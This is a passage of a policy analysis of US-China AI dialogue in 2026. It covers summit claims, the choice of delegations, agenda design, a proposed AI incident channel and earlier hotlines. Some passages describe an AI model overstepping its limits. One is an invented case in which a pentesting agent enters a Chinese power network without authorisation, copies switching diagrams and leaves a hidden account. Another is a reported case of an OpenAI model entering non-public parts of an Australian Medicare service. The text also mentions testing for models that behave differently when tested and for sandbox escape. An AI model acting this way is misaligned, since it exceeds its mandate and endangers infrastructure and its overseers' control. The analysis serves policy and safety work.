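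"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. A junior officer who watches a screen is involved in a decision even if he has no time or authority to stop it.

Bessent's account and the Chinese readout could differ for a few reasons. The leaders may have reached a private understanding that Beijing prefers not to publish, perhaps because its military has not approved the wording. Bessent may also have applied Xi's general remark about human control to military decisions, a natural reading but one Xi could later reject. Or Trump may have raised the matter and heard no objection, as may have happened with the name "super intelligence".

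The history of the Lima statement makes a finished agreement the least likely of these. Sullivan said that the two governments needed more than a year to settle one sentence on nuclear weapons, which both then published. There were no reports before Shenzhen of a similar negotiation about conventional forces. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, it is best treated as an American description of a conversation. The account is still of some use because an American official has now publicly stated a limit that Chinese negotiators can quote back to Washington.

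### What Trump said about guardrails

Another claim from Shenzhen was reported more firmly than the evidence supports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to establish the guardrails, but its source is an interview Trump gave to NBC News after the meeting.

Trump's answers in that interview were more modest. He said that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what he meant by minimal, he replied that they had not got into definitions. *Trump* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., carried the same two answers from a Reuters report. By his account, the leaders shared an opinion but did not choose any guardrails, and he did not say that they had told officials to draft some.

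BigGo Finance may have overstated another result. It reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, which expires in January 2027, but Reuters reported after the meeting that the truce's future was still undecided.

Trump sounded more definite in a Fox News interview. He said that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention such rules.

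Over eight weeks, Trump moved from leaving AI where it was, to refusing to work with Xi on governing it, to endorsing unspecified joint guardrails. The last position gives American officials more room than the first two, but they would be unwise to rely on it for long, because he had already reversed himself once and neither government had written it down.

### The exchange promised for November

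There is no public record that the exchange promised for November took place, and neither government is known to have announced a date, participants or a result. On 23 November, Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. The event shows continued interest among specialists but is not evidence of a meeting.

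Officials may still have met. The Chinese side described the AI talks in New York in a single sentence, and a video call between a few specialists in late November would have been easier to miss. The two governments could also decide that Trump and Xi's discussion of AI in Shenzhen, with Bessent present in the city, fulfilled the promise, as "exchange" is loose enough to cover that conversation. But Xinhua had written of a "round" of the dialogue, which suggests a meeting of officials.

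A missed deadline seems more likely than a secret meeting. China's Commerce Ministry announced the Board of Trade's first video meeting, held on 13 November, and it had confirmed the AI talks in New York within four days. Both governments would have gained from showing that they had kept their word, and a brief announcement would have had no downside. Their silence is some evidence that they didn't meet, though weaker than a statement that they had postponed the meeting.

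A short delay would do little harm by itself. Governments often miss dates for technical meetings, and November was crowded with an American election, the new Board of Trade and a summit.

### Miami in December

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to the September texts, each leader intended to attend the summit the other was hosting.

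Trade is likely to take up much of the meeting. AsiaOne reports that the leaders appear to have left two matters for Miami: the final tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and the future of the truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". No comparable decision on AI is publicly known to be awaiting the leaders' approval. They could still name a new date for the overdue exchange, or put the understanding on military decisions into a text that both governments publish.

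## Which officials lead and why it matters

Even if Trump and Xi set a new date in Miami, officials below them will have to arrange the meeting and follow up on it. How well they do so depends largely on whether the lead official has access to the leader, the power to commit other agencies, technical knowledge and time.

Access matters most when a decision is stuck. An official who talks to the president every week can get an answer in a day, while the head of a department may wait months. The power to commit other agencies matters because no single ministry in either country is in charge of AI. A promise to report serious incidents might require action from the agencies that test models, the agencies that defend computer networks, and the armed forces. Technical knowledge helps a negotiator notice when the other side is avoiding a question. Officials also need time to read drafts and answer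 the other government's messages.

Hardly anyone has all four. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models have very little say in decisions made by people without that knowledge. The paper still considers mistrust a fundamental obstacle, but the gap helps explain why a promise between leaders can produce a channel for talks without a lasting process.

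### The delegations of 2024 and 2026

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US leads | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, State Department | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary; Jamieson Greer, US Trade Representative |
| Chinese leads | Yang Tao, head of the Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, Foreign Ministry | He Lifeng, vice premier; Li Chenggang, trade negotiator, Commerce Ministry |
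| Others known to have taken part | Chinese officials from the planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator | Working-level teams, with no public list of names |
| Other business | None | Trade, investment and rare earths |

Brookings and Singer both describe the American team in Geneva as technical experts, while Asia Society blames "generalist" diplomats and White House staff for the channel ending so soon. These accounts differ mostly over what counts as technical. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, but neither ran an organisation that tests models. The Chinese team was also more mixed than most American accounts suggest, since its diplomats were joined by officials from four agencies with some responsibility for AI.

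The 2026 delegations were much more senior. Yang headed one department of the Foreign Ministry and could not give orders to the science ministry. He Lifeng sits on the Communist Party's Politburo and until 2023 ran the planning agency, which now helps prepare China's AI law. Bessent is a cabinet member, while Chhabra and Center worked a few levels below the president.

Beijing's choice of trade officials was not obvious beforehand. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China wanted technical engagement instead of political talks and would spend a month deciding which ministries to send. Brookings passed on a rumour that Beijing might choose Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. In the end, the two trade teams met at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which lent them space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much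 of midtown Manhattan. Stanciuc reports that the working-level teams continued the next day. Neither government has said that those teams included people who test AI models.

Asia Society suggests that a government's choice of officials to lead the dialogue shows how it thinks about the problem. Beijing chose the Foreign Ministry's North American department over its arms control department in 2024, and chose its trade team in 2026. Both times it picked officials who already dealt with Washington on other matters, which is consistent with seeing AI as one part of a wider relationship. Washington moved the subject from security officials to economic ones.

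### The case for economic officials

Bessent has the access that Chhabra and Center lacked. A senior administration official called Bessent and Greer "the point guys on China" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). Because Bessent can say that Trump directed the AI dialogue, other departments are less likely to ignore his requests.

Curi and Caputo report that the Treasury Secretary also helped repair relations between the administration and Anthropic after the company fell out with the Pentagon, and that businesses and operators of critical infrastructure trust him. That trust matters because federal testing is voluntary. A company that has just had an accident might call a Treasury Secretary it trusts before it calls an agency that has no legal power to demand information about it.

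Regular contact is another advantage. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, so the two teams knew each other and expected to meet again. If one side misled the other about an AI incident, it would face the same people at the next tariff meeting. The Geneva delegations met only once, and neither had much to lose by disappointing the other.

The arrangement also suits Beijing, because pairing a vice premier with a cabinet secretary gives China the equal standing it wants, and He Lifeng can tell several ministries to cooperate. But Brookings quotes Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as writing that political authority "only helps if both sides bring real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise".

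### The case against them

Bessent has more influence over some departments than others. He had publicly described differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. AsiaOne reports that he played them down after Shenzhen, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". The dispute matters beyond chips because Lutnick's department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main centre for testing AI models. Bessent would have to borrow expert testers from Lutnick for the talks with China. Lutnick also has his own role in AI diplomacy, and led AI discussions at a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina in September.

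Neither lead official has authority over his country's military. Bessent announced the supposed understanding on AI in military decisions, but the Pentagon would have to carry it out. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to a vice premier for the economy. Talks led by these two men are therefore a poor place to settle how either military uses AI.

Limited time is a more everyday problem. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects that coordinating so many agencies will stretch Bessent's small staff. In New York, officials discussed AI, tariffs and rare earths over several hours, with a flexible agenda. A long tariff dispute can then use up the time for AI, even if nobody has decided that AI matters less.

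The trade setting could also encourage negotiators to link AI to other issues. Greer said that chip controls were not part of the discussion, which removed the most obvious bargain. But according to Global Times, China's Commerce Ministry counts the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, so Beijing could respond to a new tariff by postponing both. There is no evidence that it has done this.

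Brookings recommends pairing senior officials with technical experts from the main government agencies. This would keep most of the benefits of involving Bessent and He, and the experts could continue working on AI when the two are busy with trade issues such as soybeans.

### The technical bodies that could take part

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the obvious American candidate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, though it cannot block a release. Asia Society considers it essential to any serious exchange on frontier models because it regularly works with the leading developers.

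CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out Trump's executive order on testing. Chinese officials might also have reservations about CAISI, since it assesses Chinese models and American arguments about China draw on its findings.

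The Energy Department has expertise in testing AI models for weapons risks. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks weapons misuse may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants weapons knowledge to reach third parties. The National Security Agency also knows a great deal about AI and hacking, but Beijing is unlikely to welcome an American spy agency to an early meeting.

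China has no exact equivalent of CAISI. The nearest is probably the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions launched in 2025. Shanghai AI Lab, which runs evaluations for extreme risks, could supply much of the same knowledge. Neither has the power to give companies orders. The internet regulator and the industry ministry do, but their main experience is in other areas. Asia Society concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

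There is no public record of CAISI, the Chinese association or the Shanghai laboratory attending the New York talks. If Bessent's planned exchange on testing goes ahead, organizations like these will probably have to take part. Two trade delegations could agree that models need testing, but they could not usefully compare methods for telling whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

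### Kerry and Xie

The climate talks between John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua are a good example of what experienced officials can achieve. During the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, Kerry was Secretary of State and Xie was a senior Chinese negotiator. Biden made Kerry his climate envoy in 2021, and Beijing brought Xie out of retirement to work opposite him. Unlike Bessent and He, each man worked on one subject, with specialist staff.

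In November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the United States and China announced a joint declaration. They promised to cooperate on methane and to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s. China suspended the climate talks the following August over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, before the working group had started work.

Kerry and Xie stayed in touch informally, but they could not restart official talks on their own. Biden and Xi restarted them in Bali in November 2022. A year later the envoys produced the Sunnylands statement, which the two governments published on the eve of the Woodside summit. The statement put the working group into operation, and both countries said that their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. This was an important step for China, whose existing targets mainly covered carbon dioxide.

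Their acquaintance probably helped them settle details quickly once politics allowed it, but it did not protect the talks from a dispute over Taiwan. The working group took two years to start functioning after it was announced. By that standard, an AI incident channel still unfinished after ten weeks is not unusually late.

Both envoys left their posts in early 2024. The working group continued under their successors, John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin, who led a meeting in Washington that May. It ended after Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement again. Having staff and a regular format had kept the climate talks going when the officials changed, but that was not enough once the American president had different aims.

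### How Track 2 experts carry ideas

Track 2 talks include think-tank scholars, former officials, company researchers and Chinese professors who advise their government. Singer, for example, convenes dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. Participants can learn which words the other side finds objectionable and report back to officials they know.

They cannot replace those officials. At a Brookings event in October, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). An official dialogue shows Chinese institutions that their leaders approve of the subject. Without that approval, a Chinese expert may fully agree with an American proposal but be unable to act on it.

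The idea of cooperating on model testing can be traced from unofficial proposals to an official speech. On 13 May 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Singer proposed that the two governments begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks and share their best practices. In July, Brookings endorsed a similar idea from Singer and another researcher, Christina Knight, and specified testing before release. In his November speech, Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

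The wording is close, but the link is fairly weak. Bessent was already talking about "best practices" in May. The focus on testing before release came later, after Trump's June executive order had made it domestic US policy. Bessent's advisers could have taken the idea from that order, from the companies or from CAISI. His speech also came from only one government and was not part of the September agreement. The case would be much stronger if a Treasury official said that Singer's proposal had influenced the speech.

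The participant who credited Track 2 meetings with getting AI onto the Woodside agenda saw the process from inside, but also had a reason to think the meetings were worthwhile. Together, the two cases suggest that unofficial experts help prepare topics for officials, though neither shows that an official text would have been different without them.

Experts also adapt their advice to what governments have already decided. At the October event, Sheehan named two good results for the November exchange: a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving AI incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. The two governments had announced versions of both in September, so the experts were mainly urging them to carry out those plans.

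### Friendship between leaders, and officials who leave

Trump and Xi publicly present their relationship as friendly. Ng describes them holding hands and hugging briefly in Shenzhen, where Trump praised their "very special relationship". Nine days earlier, Bessent had told a New York audience that the two men had "forged a friendship built on mutual respect" (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

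The same two leaders supported talks on both trade and AI, but the AI talks have advanced more slowly, which suggests that this friendship cannot replace working staff. Progress has been slower partly because AI is a harder subject, but also because the trade negotiators had long practice with each other, while the incident channel still had no publicly known staff in mid-November, as EconoTimes noted.

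Good relations between the two leaders still help. They make summits more frequent and reduce the risk that a hawkish colleague will accuse a US official of being soft for taking a call from a Chinese counterpart. But other officials have to do the detailed work, such as writing a list of contacts or checking a translation.

Talks that depend on a few people can lapse when those people leave. The Geneva channel disappeared after Biden left office, and so did Center's post at the State Department. Chhabra, one of the few Americans who had led official AI talks with China, later joined Anthropic, a company that the White House would come to distrust. Sarah Beran, who had handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, became president of the National Committee on US-China Relations in November 2026. A new administration can still draw on what these former officials know, but it has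 to ask them.

The current talks have a similar weakness. If Bessent left, the tariff negotiations could continue under Greer, whose office has permanent trade staff. But the AI talks would lose the official who proposed the incident channel, and his standing with the companies and He Lifeng. He Lifeng turns 72 in 2027 and may retire around the time of the Communist Party congress due that autumn. Neither government has publicly named a deputy who would take over the AI work.

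## How the talks and the incident channel are designed

The AI talks are more likely to survive a change of officials if their format doesn't depend on particular people. A successor can follow a fixed schedule, and a duty officer with a written procedure can answer a warning at night without first reaching a cabinet secretary. The September texts gave a month for one exchange but no procedure, so most of the design is still undecided, as far as is publicly known.

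### Narrow or broad agenda

A narrow agenda is easier to agree on because neither government gives up anything it values. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand and reach each other so that an accident is less likely to escalate. They would not slow AI development in either country or change which one is ahead, and they include no enforcement or verification. The drawback is that a channel for reporting accidents does not make them less likely to happen.

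The other extreme is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on AI smarter than people at every mental task. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would monitor any large group of advanced chips. This would address the danger of such AI directly, but Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would lose its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist.

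The Trump administration has ruled out anything close to this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now. According to China Daily, he said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations, and suggested discussing standards and guidelines instead.

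Negotiators could also leave out military uses. A commentary in The Diplomat (2024) argued that officials would speak more candidly if the talks excluded security, since most AI is civilian. But some of the worst misunderstandings would involve armed forces. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that a group of American and Chinese security experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The group's proposals include human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, and a purely civilian dialogue could not settle that.

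The agreed subject, "risks and benefits", is broad enough for either side to raise almost anything. Before the New York meeting, the Americans reportedly planned to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats (Stanciuc, citing Nikkei). The broad wording helped the governments agree in September, but it leaves them to argue over the agenda at each meeting.

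### Regular meetings and working groups

Occasional meetings let officials wait until they have something to discuss. But each one needs senior leaders to push for it again, and the 28 months after Geneva show how long that can take. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue instead. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

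Scheduling regular talks also lets a government cancel them as a protest. China called off the maritime meetings in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When the meetings resumed in 2024, the officers already had an agreed format.

Godek and Elmgren propose using the AI dialogue to agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterward. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. A working group could spend months defining an "AI incident", which ministers rarely have time to do. In September, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the two governments' emphasis on working-level contact suggested they were trying to make stability more durable.

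Working groups have weaknesses too. Their members may agree on a definition that no minister ever adopts, and every extra participant makes secrets harder to keep. Company representatives are a particular problem because they know the most about accidents involving their models but also have the strongest reasons to play those accidents down.

### Private talks, without chips

Confidential talks let an official admit that a test failed or that a warning arrived late. They also suit Beijing. An analyst interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that China so far seems to prefer private bilateral channels for substantive discussions and multilateral forums for publicity, especially when it worries about escalation.

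Secrecy lets each government describe the same conversation differently, as happened after Shenzhen, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. It also keeps lessons from people who could use them, such as power companies with the same faulty software. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure and keep the messages private. Washington and Moscow did this in 1963, when they published the agreement on their hotline along with its technical details.

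Washington kept chip controls out of its proposal for the channel. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, supports that separation and argues that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". If the two were linked, a dispute over export licences could delay a warning that both governments would want to receive. But separating them also excludes the subject Beijing cares about most and may add to Chinese suspicion that the talks are a trap. Thorbecke finds that suspicion expressed by a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

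Beijing could still ask for something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel roughly the same need for the channel, as they write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. As evidence that the need is becoming more equal, they cite China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Because China is planning for such emergencies at home, it has its own reasons to want warnings from abroad.

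### The channel step by step

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that shape any system for reporting AI incidents: its purpose, who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. For the US-China channel, the public record covers only the purpose, which is to prevent misunderstandings, and part of who reports to whom, since the two governments will report to each other.

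The table follows one warning from start to finish.

| Step | What has to happen | Public so far | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that an AI system has gone wrong | China plans to encourage companies to report incidents, and the US tests some models before release | How a company's report would reach the officials who run the channel |
| Decision to notify | An official judges the event serious enough | Bessent spoke first of national security incidents and later of "serious" ones | The threshold, who decides, and how quickly |
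| Message | The sender describes what happened | Bessent wants it to be prompt | The language, the format and the facts it must contain |
| Receipt | Someone on duty reads the message and confirms it | Nothing | The agency, its staff, its hours and the time allowed for an answer |
| Verification | The receiver checks the account | Nothing | What evidence the sender has to supply |
| Response | Both sides contain the problem | Nothing | Whether either must help, or hold off from retaliating |
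| Closure | Both sides agree that the incident is over | Nothing | Who decides, and whether a review follows |

Elmgren and Koh set the threshold at an AI incident, which they define as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate, would not count. The channel would carry only technical facts, not intelligence or arguments about blame.

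Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The State Department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with other governments. On the Chinese end, the Foreign Ministry could work with the internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military ones. Their plan would staff the channel with people used to this work, but would move it away from Bessent and He Lifeng, who have more influence.

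Existing reporting deadlines for companies are too long to copy. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, and 60 days after it is resolved to send a final report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Those deadlines suit a regulator investigating a fault, but a government that thinks it is under attack could make its most important decisions on the first day. The EU's final report would still be a good model for closing an incident.

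### An invented accident in a Chinese power network

Suppose an American company uses an AI agent to test the defences of a client's electrical equipment. The client's list of internet addresses is out of date, and one address on it now belongs to a power operator in a Chinese province. The agent finds an old password and gets in. It copies diagrams showing how the operator switches its lines, then creates an extra account so that it can continue later. Nobody told it to enter a Chinese network, and nothing breaks. The operator's staff notice the intruder at 2 a.m. in Beijing, 1 p.m. in Washington.

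In one version, the governments have a channel but no criteria for using it. In the other, they have agreed to report any unauthorised entry by an AI system into the other country's critical infrastructure, even if it does no damage. They must send a first notice within six hours of learning of the entry and acknowledge questions within an hour, and they have told their companies to report such entries immediately.

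| | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, no criteria | Nothing, because the company hasn't noticed | Someone using American servers is inside a power network and has copied its switching diagrams |
| One hour, agreed criteria | Nothing, unless Beijing has already asked | The same, but it has a specific question to send and a duty officer to send it to |
| One day, no criteria | The company has stopped the agent and told one agency, where lawyers are debating whether the event is serious enough to report | The servers belong to an American company, the intruder left a hidden account, and Washington has been silent |
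| One day, agreed criteria | Which agent entered, what its instructions were and what it copied | The American account, which it can compare with the operator's own records |

Criteria make little difference in the first hour because they don't help the company notice its mistake sooner. Beijing would probably know first, because China's cybersecurity rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour since November 2025. The channel therefore has to let the governments ask questions as well as send warnings, but Bessent has described only warnings from each government about incidents involving its own models.

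By the end of the first day, the difference is large. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger for international action works only if it is clear what data each party has at each point. In this case the company has the evidence that the entry was an accident, the Chinese operator has the evidence of what the agent did, and neither government has both until someone sends a message.

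Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack at several points. A hostile state preparing to cut the power in a war would also copy diagrams and leave a hidden account, and Washington has accused Chinese state hackers of doing this in American networks. When the company shuts the agent down, the sudden disconnection could look like a spy fleeing after being discovered. If a transformer happens to fail that afternoon, Chinese officials may assume that the intruder caused it. They may also take silence from Washington as an admission.

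A warning would not remove all doubt, because a government that had deliberately attacked could use the channel to call the attack an accident. Chinese officials would want to see the agent's instructions and a record of when it acted. The company might refuse, because those records could reveal how its product works. The governments could avoid that dispute by agreeing beforehand on which records the sender has to provide.

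The wrong definition could also keep this event off the channel. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition it probably wouldn't count, because it doesn't require a large-scale emergency response. They would also leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms, so Chinese officials who suspected the US government might use a different line from the one the Americans were watching. A better threshold would include harmless events that the other side could easily misread. It would produce more messages and more false alarms, but handling them would give the operators practice.

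Something similar has already happened to a US ally. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. But the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to a November report in Information Age. China would probably assume something worse after three months of silence. Washington might do the same if the model were Chinese, since Bessent told CNBC in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

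### Three earlier arrangements

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent urgent messages home by handing them to a telegraph company's messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes him recalling that the embassy could only pray the messenger would go straight to the office and not stop to chat with a girl. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct line in June 1963. It used teleprinters because written messages were easier to translate carefully, and operators sent test messages every hour.

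US and Soviet leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent Moscow a message explaining that US aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. The Soviets could have mistaken this movement for an attack, and an AI channel would serve to prevent similar misunderstandings. Leaders also used the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that was a real conflict that better communication could not resolve.

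The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but agreed on criteria for nuclear accidents only in 1971. The 1971 agreement required each to notify the other about an accident that could set off a nuclear weapon, and about some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests an AI version in which governments would also give notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. The 1971 agreement shows that a hotline can be useful before governments agree on criteria for using it, though leaders then had only a few known weapons and crises to worry about, while an AI accident might start in any of thousands of companies.

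The US-China lines have a much worse record. The two countries set up a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a military telephone link in 2008. American calls went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea, and Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, told Fortune (2023) that the phone "just rang". Military officials from the two countries spoke about 24 hours later. China also declined a call from the US defense secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and its defense ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for talking.

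Procedure is part of the problem. Elmgren and Koh write that the military link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so it would be useless on the first day of the hypothetical accident. But faster equipment would not have helped in 2023, when Beijing seems to have refused to talk to show its anger.

The military link has also worked at least once. In 2020, after US officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used it to reassure his counterpart. China was the worried side that time, so it had an obvious reason to listen. An AI channel may therefore work better for a warning that Beijing needs than for a complaint from Washington.

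The cyber agreement of September 2015 had the most complete design of the three. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and that each would answer the other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity. Ministers were to meet twice a year. A hotline would let officials raise requests that had stalled at a lower level.

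The ministers kept to that schedule at first, meeting in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, and officials held a practice exercise between meetings. Little is publicly known about how anyone used the hotline. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that China-based groups were breaking into fewer companies, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the ministerial meetings with a new dialogue, which met only once. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

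The AI channel most resembles this last case, because both concern civilian networks and private companies and both came out of leaders' summits. The cyber ministers met three times in just over a year because the agreement set a schedule, but that schedule lapsed less than a year into the next presidency.

### Starting small with tests

Some experts would start the AI talks with a narrower scope because the cyber agreement covered so much. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that the two sides should try "selective sharing" rather than start by negotiating exactly what each must disclose. They could discuss a few worrying incidents, using public information at first, and add more over time. For example, American and Chinese officials could compare when they would have wanted a warning about the Medicare breach and what they would have asked.

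At the same event, Sheehan suggested more technical subjects. Specialists could compare how they test for loss of control and for models behaving differently when they recognise a test, and how they build sandboxes, which are sealed test environments that a capable model cannot escape. The Diplomat's commentary called sharing test procedures politically achievable in 2024.

The objection is that methods can reveal capabilities even if nobody shares a result. If American specialists describe a difficult new hacking test, their Chinese counterparts can infer that American models have already passed the easier ones. Instructions for getting a model to show its full hacking ability during a test would also help someone who wanted to use that ability. A hostile reader could learn from a detailed description of a sandbox where to look for weaknesses.

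Chan's approach partly meets this objection, because sharing information that is already public gives away very little. The other side also learns less from it, and Chan accepts that distrust could hold the exchange back. Governments face a harder choice once the public material runs out. They could share the general form of a test, such as how long it lasts and who reviews it, while keeping the tasks and scores private. American scientists set a precedent for sharing a safeguard but not the weapon during the Cold War, when they told the Soviets about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear arms.

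Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is more concerned about what happens after an incident. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. Working on those criteria is probably safer than exchanging tests, because officials can decide that entering a power network requires a warning within six hours without revealing how well any model can do it.

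Experts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group in California, put more weight on practice, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make that case in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. In April, Steve Kelly travelled to China with two other American researchers to discuss loss of control of AI, which Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) present in *Ahead of Beijing* as a common cause for the two countries. Regular contact would deal with simple failures, such as an operator who doesn't recognise the caller or a translator who doesn't know the technical terms, though it would not have made Beijing answer the phone in 2023. The two governments could start by exchanging a weekly test message, which would reveal nothing about any model.

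## Events outside the talks that speed or stall them

A weekly test message would take little effort, but an official in each capital still has to want to send it, and that depends partly on events unrelated to the channel's design.

Outside events can affect the talks by changing how dangerous AI looks or how politically risky it is to be seen cooperating. If a new model can break into banks, officials who had ignored AI risks will want to know what the other country's models can do. An American official who meets Chinese counterparts during a spying scandal will face harder questions at home.

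Governments can also deliberately make talks harder to hold through issue linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on another. For example, Beijing might refuse to discuss AI until Washington sells it better chips. The threat would work only if Washington wanted the talks, and if Beijing carried it out, Beijing would lose whatever it hoped to gain from them. The Biden administration preferred to keep subjects separate, a policy of "compartmentalization", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*.

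### How Mythos changed minds in Washington

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company said in April 2026 that Mythos had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other programs. Anthropic gave only selected users access to the model.

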